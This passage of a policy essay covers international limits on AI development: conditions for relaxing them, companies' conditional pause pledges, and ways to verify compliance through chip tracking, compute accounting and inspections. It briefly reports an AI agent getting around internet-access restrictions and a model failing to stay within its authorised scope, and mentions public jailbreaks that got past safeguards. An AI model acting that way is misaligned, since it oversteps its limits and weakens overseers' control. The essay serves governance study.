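Each simple rule for relaxing the limits has a weakness. If the limits expire on a fixed date, companies can spend the last year preparing for a race. If they loosen after a period without serious accidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause an accident. A safe record with small models is also weak evidence about large ones. A panel of experts could judge whether researchers have solved the main safety problems, but governments may not accept its verdict.

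Passing a technical test can be misleading. Finke describes a test in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a system's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

He proposes imposing the limits at once and settling the conditions for loosening them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

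Setting the limits at the start avoids the delay of a framework convention, which leaves them for later. But it gives an advantage to any party that wants the limits to lapse, since that party can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Keeping the limits in force until the parties agreed on conditions would remove that advantage, though fewer governments might sign. A compute ceiling left unchanged for five years would also end up 243 times too loose if algorithms improved threefold each year.

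### Companies that would slow down if others did

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 its scaling policy stopped requiring a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A condition based on the company's lead is different from one based on what rivals do.

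| What both companies promise | If they are level | If A is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **To pause if safeguards are inadequate** | Both pause | Both pause |
| **To pause only with a significant lead** | Neither pauses | A pauses until B gets close |
| **To pause if the other does** | Both pause, if someone arranges it | Both pause, if someone arranges it |

Under the lead condition, two evenly matched companies can keep their promises without ever slowing down, even if both believe their models are dangerous. A pause would matter most in a close race, when companies are most likely to be level. Each company also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

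In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a joint approach with three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and said his company would match the promise on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Neither promised unconditionally to slow down. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

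Both companies agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, signed later that month. These auditors may see much less than evaluators who work inside a company every day. Neither the Accord nor its December deadlines limit the pace of development, and competition law may deter companies from agreeing on such a limit among themselves.

OpenAI provided the clearest cases of restraint that autumn. In September it paused training and other work with its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI did not wait for a rival to do the same, but both decisions followed problems with its own models, which a company has commercial reasons to fix.

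### Whether conditions are an excuse

Critics say conditional promises let every party look willing without any of them acting. The European Union's climate offer for 2020 supports this criticism. The EU promised to cut emissions by 20% in any case, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. Nobody had defined "comparable" or decided who would judge it, and the EU never adopted the higher target.

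One argument for conditional duties is that parties often break unconditional promises when they become hard to keep. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when its target became expensive, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause as competition grew. A company that stops alone may also lose its influence over how others build the technology. This argument is strong for long pauses but weak for publishing test results or giving evaluators access, because those measures give away little to competitors.

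The EU's offer sensibly combined a floor that applied regardless with a higher target that depended on what others did, but nobody could tell when the condition for the higher target was met. A company could avoid this problem by promising to admit evaluators now, and to stop all training runs above a stated size within thirty days of two named rivals making the same promise. If the rivals signed and the company was still running training above that size after thirty days, everyone would know that it had broken its promise.

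## Verification of each party's obligation

A company that promises to stop large training runs if two rivals do the same needs a way to check whether they have stopped, and governments have the same problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement may be politically feasible only if states can verify it.

Inspectors must know what a party owes before they can tell whether it is keeping its promise. If two parties, A and B, jointly promise ten safety tests without agreeing on a split and complete only seven, inspectors can count the completed tests but can't tell which party failed to do its share.

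Better instruments can't verify whether a party has done its share of a collective commitment if that share was never specified. Satellites can trace a large methane leak to a particular gas field, but the Global Methane Pledge doesn't require any member to cut its emissions by a particular amount, so the leak can't show that a member has breached its obligation.

### Four ways to check

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
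|---|---|---|
| **Self-reporting** | What a party claims, and whether it reported on time | Whether the claim is true |
| **Expert review** | Whether a report is complete, consistent and based on accepted methods | Anything missing from the records |
| **Inspection** | What was at a particular place on a particular day | Other places and other days |
| **Technical monitoring** | What a device measured over a whole period | Equipment that nobody is monitoring |

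Self-reporting is weak evidence, but it makes the other methods more useful. If a state declares 5,000 chips and an inspector counts 8,000, the false declaration is itself a breach, whatever the state was doing with the extra chips.

Current rules on AI compute go little further than self-reporting. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary testing. All three relied on the compute figures that developers reported, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

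### Reporting and review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement relies on the first two methods. Parties must submit a transparency report every two years, except that the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. Each report contains an inventory of the country's emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Experts from other countries review the report, and other governments can then question the party in a public session.

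The agreement requires this process to be non-intrusive and non-punitive. The detailed rules that governments adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018 bar reviewers from judging whether a party's NDC or domestic policies are adequate.

Suppose a country promises to emit no more than 100 million tonnes and reports 97 million. The reviewers notice that it left out 5 million tonnes from landfills, so the true figure is 102 million. They can point out the omission and recommend better reporting, and everyone can see that the country missed its target. But even if the country had been on course for 80 million tonnes when it chose the target, the reviewers could not say that 100 million was too weak.

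Governments might not have agreed to report if foreign experts could grade their ambition. The reports are still useful to those who are free to judge it, such as campaigners, rival governments and courts. A judge applying the International Court of Justice's standard of "highest possible ambition" would need the kind of data the reports contain.

A similar review of AI companies could confirm that one company applied its 20% threshold and another its 50% threshold, without establishing which was acceptable. Technical checks have the same shortcoming. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even solid proof that a developer trained a model under a compute limit does not show that the limit addresses the danger.

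### From counting chips to banning research

Duties are easier to check if a breach leaves physical traces or affects outsiders. The studies of AI verification support roughly this order, from easiest to hardest:

| Duty | What outsiders can observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Declare chips and data centres** | Buildings, power use, sales records | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
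| **2. Test a model before release** | The test report, and the model once it is public | Showing that the developer tested the same model it released |
| **3. Keep training runs under a ceiling** | Chip activity at declared sites | Accounting for nearly all the chips' time |
| **4. Report serious incidents** | Whether a report arrived, and when | Incidents that only the company noticed |
| **5. Refrain from banned research** | Staff, publications, code | Research can need few people and few chips |

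**Chips and data centres.** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. They conclude that the first part is the most likely to fail. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner but had located the buildings for only about 15%, though Epoch was looking only for the largest sites. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones quickly become harder to detect, and deliberate concealment could hide larger sites too. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

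If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than buildings. It assumes that well-resourced states will try to cheat. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, without any new technology.

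**Testing before release.** Anyone can check that a test report exists, and others can test the model after its release. Inspectors could use confidential computing to prove that a developer tested the right model beforehand, without seeing the developer's secrets. This hardware feature lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check because outsiders can't repeat the tests.

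**Training runs.** Proving that a site has *not* carried out a large run is harder. One approach is compute accounting, in which the operator shows what its chips were doing and inspectors calculate whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each working at 40% of its maximum speed, and inspectors examine a 90-day period:

- total time: 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours
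- operations per chip-hour: 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18
- time needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours, or 3.2% of the total

If the operator of a large site can account for 97% of its computing time, the remaining 3% is too little for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement bans training. Ruling out a run of 10^22 FLOP, the draft's lower threshold for monitoring, would require accounting for all but 0.03%. The ban would therefore be much easier to verify at such a site than the monitoring threshold. A state with ten such sites would have to keep their combined unexplained time below the limit for a single site.

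Inspectors could confirm an operator's account by re-running a sample of the declared work, but this would require a computer that both sides trust with each other's code, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to build. They see more promise in restricting the data connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but not enough for the groups to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would then need access to the hardware but not to the code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, which records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as raw evidence of what the centre's chips have been doing.

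Software can also recognise training from signs such as power use. Ansari cites a result of 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to mislead the software. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are forbidden training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It would flag about 9 or 10 of the forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs. An alarm is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but it does not prove a breach.

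The date on an incident report shows whether it was late. If no report arrives, either nothing happened or the company kept quiet, and outsiders usually need a victim or a whistleblower to tell them which. A platform that AI agents break into may notice the attack, but an accident inside the developer's own systems may have no outside witness. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that the White House Accord doesn't require reports to regulators either. The planned US-China incident channel would depend on such reports.

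**Research bans.** MIRI's draft also bans some research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how compliance could be checked. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The draft lets anyone own more than twice that many without declaring them, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

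Scher lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblower rewards, interviews, auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, and AI systems that search code for forbidden experiments. He says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. They are most likely to work on known companies, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills and a large employer can't easily hide what its staff work on. Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. So a ban could greatly slow research even if nobody could verify that it had stopped.

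### How much of the technology is ready

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, asking them to point out errors or answer technical questions. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could check compliance by itself if fully built. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

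They found that the methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that the technical methods needed substantial further research before states could rely on them. People would be a useful source of information because frontier projects involve many of them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Automation may reduce these numbers, though people will probably still build data centres and run companies.

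Several layers of verification would make violations more likely to be detected. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of revealing a violation, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of these solutions have yet to be built or tested, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

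Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. When sources disagreed about how ready a method was, he chose the more cautious rating.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Usable now** | On-site inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| **Near term** | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location, identity checks on cloud customers |
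| **Needs research** | Chips that securely count their own operations, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| **Speculative** | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them electronically |

His main finding is that some of the methods a treaty would need most are among the least developed. He cites an estimate that chips with built-in governance features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widely used. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about separate secure processors that inspectors could add to existing chips, and think developers could design and test one version in under two years. Neither estimate comes from a working system, but all three researchers agree that states willing to admit inspectors would not have to wait for such devices.

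Ansari argues that verification equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts on equipment. A state has to explain a broken seal, even though the seal doesn't show what the state did.

### Inspecting ten sites out of a hundred

Suppose a state has declared 100 data centres and inspectors choose 10 at random. If a single site is violating the agreement, the chance that they visit it is 10%. If five sites are, the chance that they visit at least one is

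1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 0.42

Each fraction is the chance that the next visit also goes to a compliant site. If one site stays in violation for a year and inspectors choose a new random 10 of the 100 sites every month, the chance that they visit that site at least once is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

A lower chance of detection requires a larger penalty. In the payoff table for two parties, restraint became the better choice once the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded 2. The penalty has to exceed 20 if others detect only 10% of breaches, but only about 2.8 if they detect 72%. Both detection rates assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. If they miss one in five, a single round of visits detects a lone violator only 8% of the time.

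To prove that a country has exceeded a national quota, inspectors must add up the compute used at all its sites. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling for each site or training run, they can prove a breach from a single visit, just as finding one hidden missile could prove a breach of the INF Treaty. If sites must also keep secure records for a year, inspectors can discover a violation that ended months before they arrived. Moving the same chips into 20 larger sites would raise the chance of visiting a lone violator in 10 inspections from 10% to 50%.

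Refusing to admit an inspector should itself be a breach. Otherwise a state could turn inspectors away and then claim that no violation had been proved. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member at short notice, and the other member has no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested one.

The text can also help show whether a company or its government is to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments should be required to report violations on their own territory. If a government reports a company that trained a forbidden model, the company is probably to blame, whereas failing to report a violation it should have noticed suggests that the government was complicit.

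### Who pays, who gives up secrets and who inspects

The parties also have to divide the cost of verification. The IAEA pays for its nuclear inspections, known as safeguards, mainly from its regular budget. Members contribute on a scale based on the one for UN dues, which largely reflects national income. The United States pays about a quarter, and lower-income members get a reduction on the safeguards portion. A state's contribution therefore does not depend on how many inspections it needs, and members without reactors still contribute. Each state also pays its own costs of keeping records and receiving inspectors.

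Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state that owns chemical weapons normally pays for the inspections that verify their storage and destruction. The AI equivalent would be to charge states for each chip they declare. The states that create the need for inspections would then pay for them, but a state could save money by declaring too few chips. Dues based on income avoid that problem, which is a good reason to prefer them in a system that starts from self-reporting.

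States also need domestic experts, and current spending does not match the amount of work. Lee and Hedlin report that the main American centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

Money can't compensate for every burden of verification. The United States and China have frontier developers, so they would have to expose far more than a country without one. An inspector who could read a company's code or copy its model might take its most valuable secrets. Declaring how many chips a company owns reveals much less than declaring what it does with them. To protect sensitive data, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors analyse it on secure computers that release little more than whether the party complied.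 States can also monitor each other by satellite, without entering any buildings, and Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START forbade the parties to interfere with such monitoring.

The choice of inspectors affects how much the parties trust inspections and how skilled the inspectors are. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missiles, while the IAEA employs an international staff, and a state can object to a particular inspector. Baker and colleagues expect that parties would more readily trust a third party not to steal secrets, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Countries without frontier developers could supply neutral inspectors, but would probably have to train them first, because most people with the right experience work for the companies under inspection.

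A few states would have special duties because of their place in the supply chain. Since advanced chips depend on a handful of suppliers such as ASML and TSMC, the governments that regulate these firms could count new chips before they spread around the world. These governments would have this duty even if they had never trained a dangerous model, because they can count the chips far more easily than anyone else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export controls could be used to test some of the necessary methods before a wider agreement exists.

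Taiwan would be the most awkward case, because China would object to its joining a treaty as a state. The IAEA set a precedent for working around this when it continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities after expelling it in 1971, under an agreement that also involved the United States. The chip-making economies could reasonably ask the other parties to pay for the monitoring and share the cost of lost sales.

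Ansari expects many importing countries to reject a system that also lets chip makers disable chips remotely, seeing it as a threat to their sovereignty. A duty to count and report new chips would give producers much less power over their customers. It would have to start while production is still concentrated, because tracking will become much harder if more countries learn to make advanced chips.
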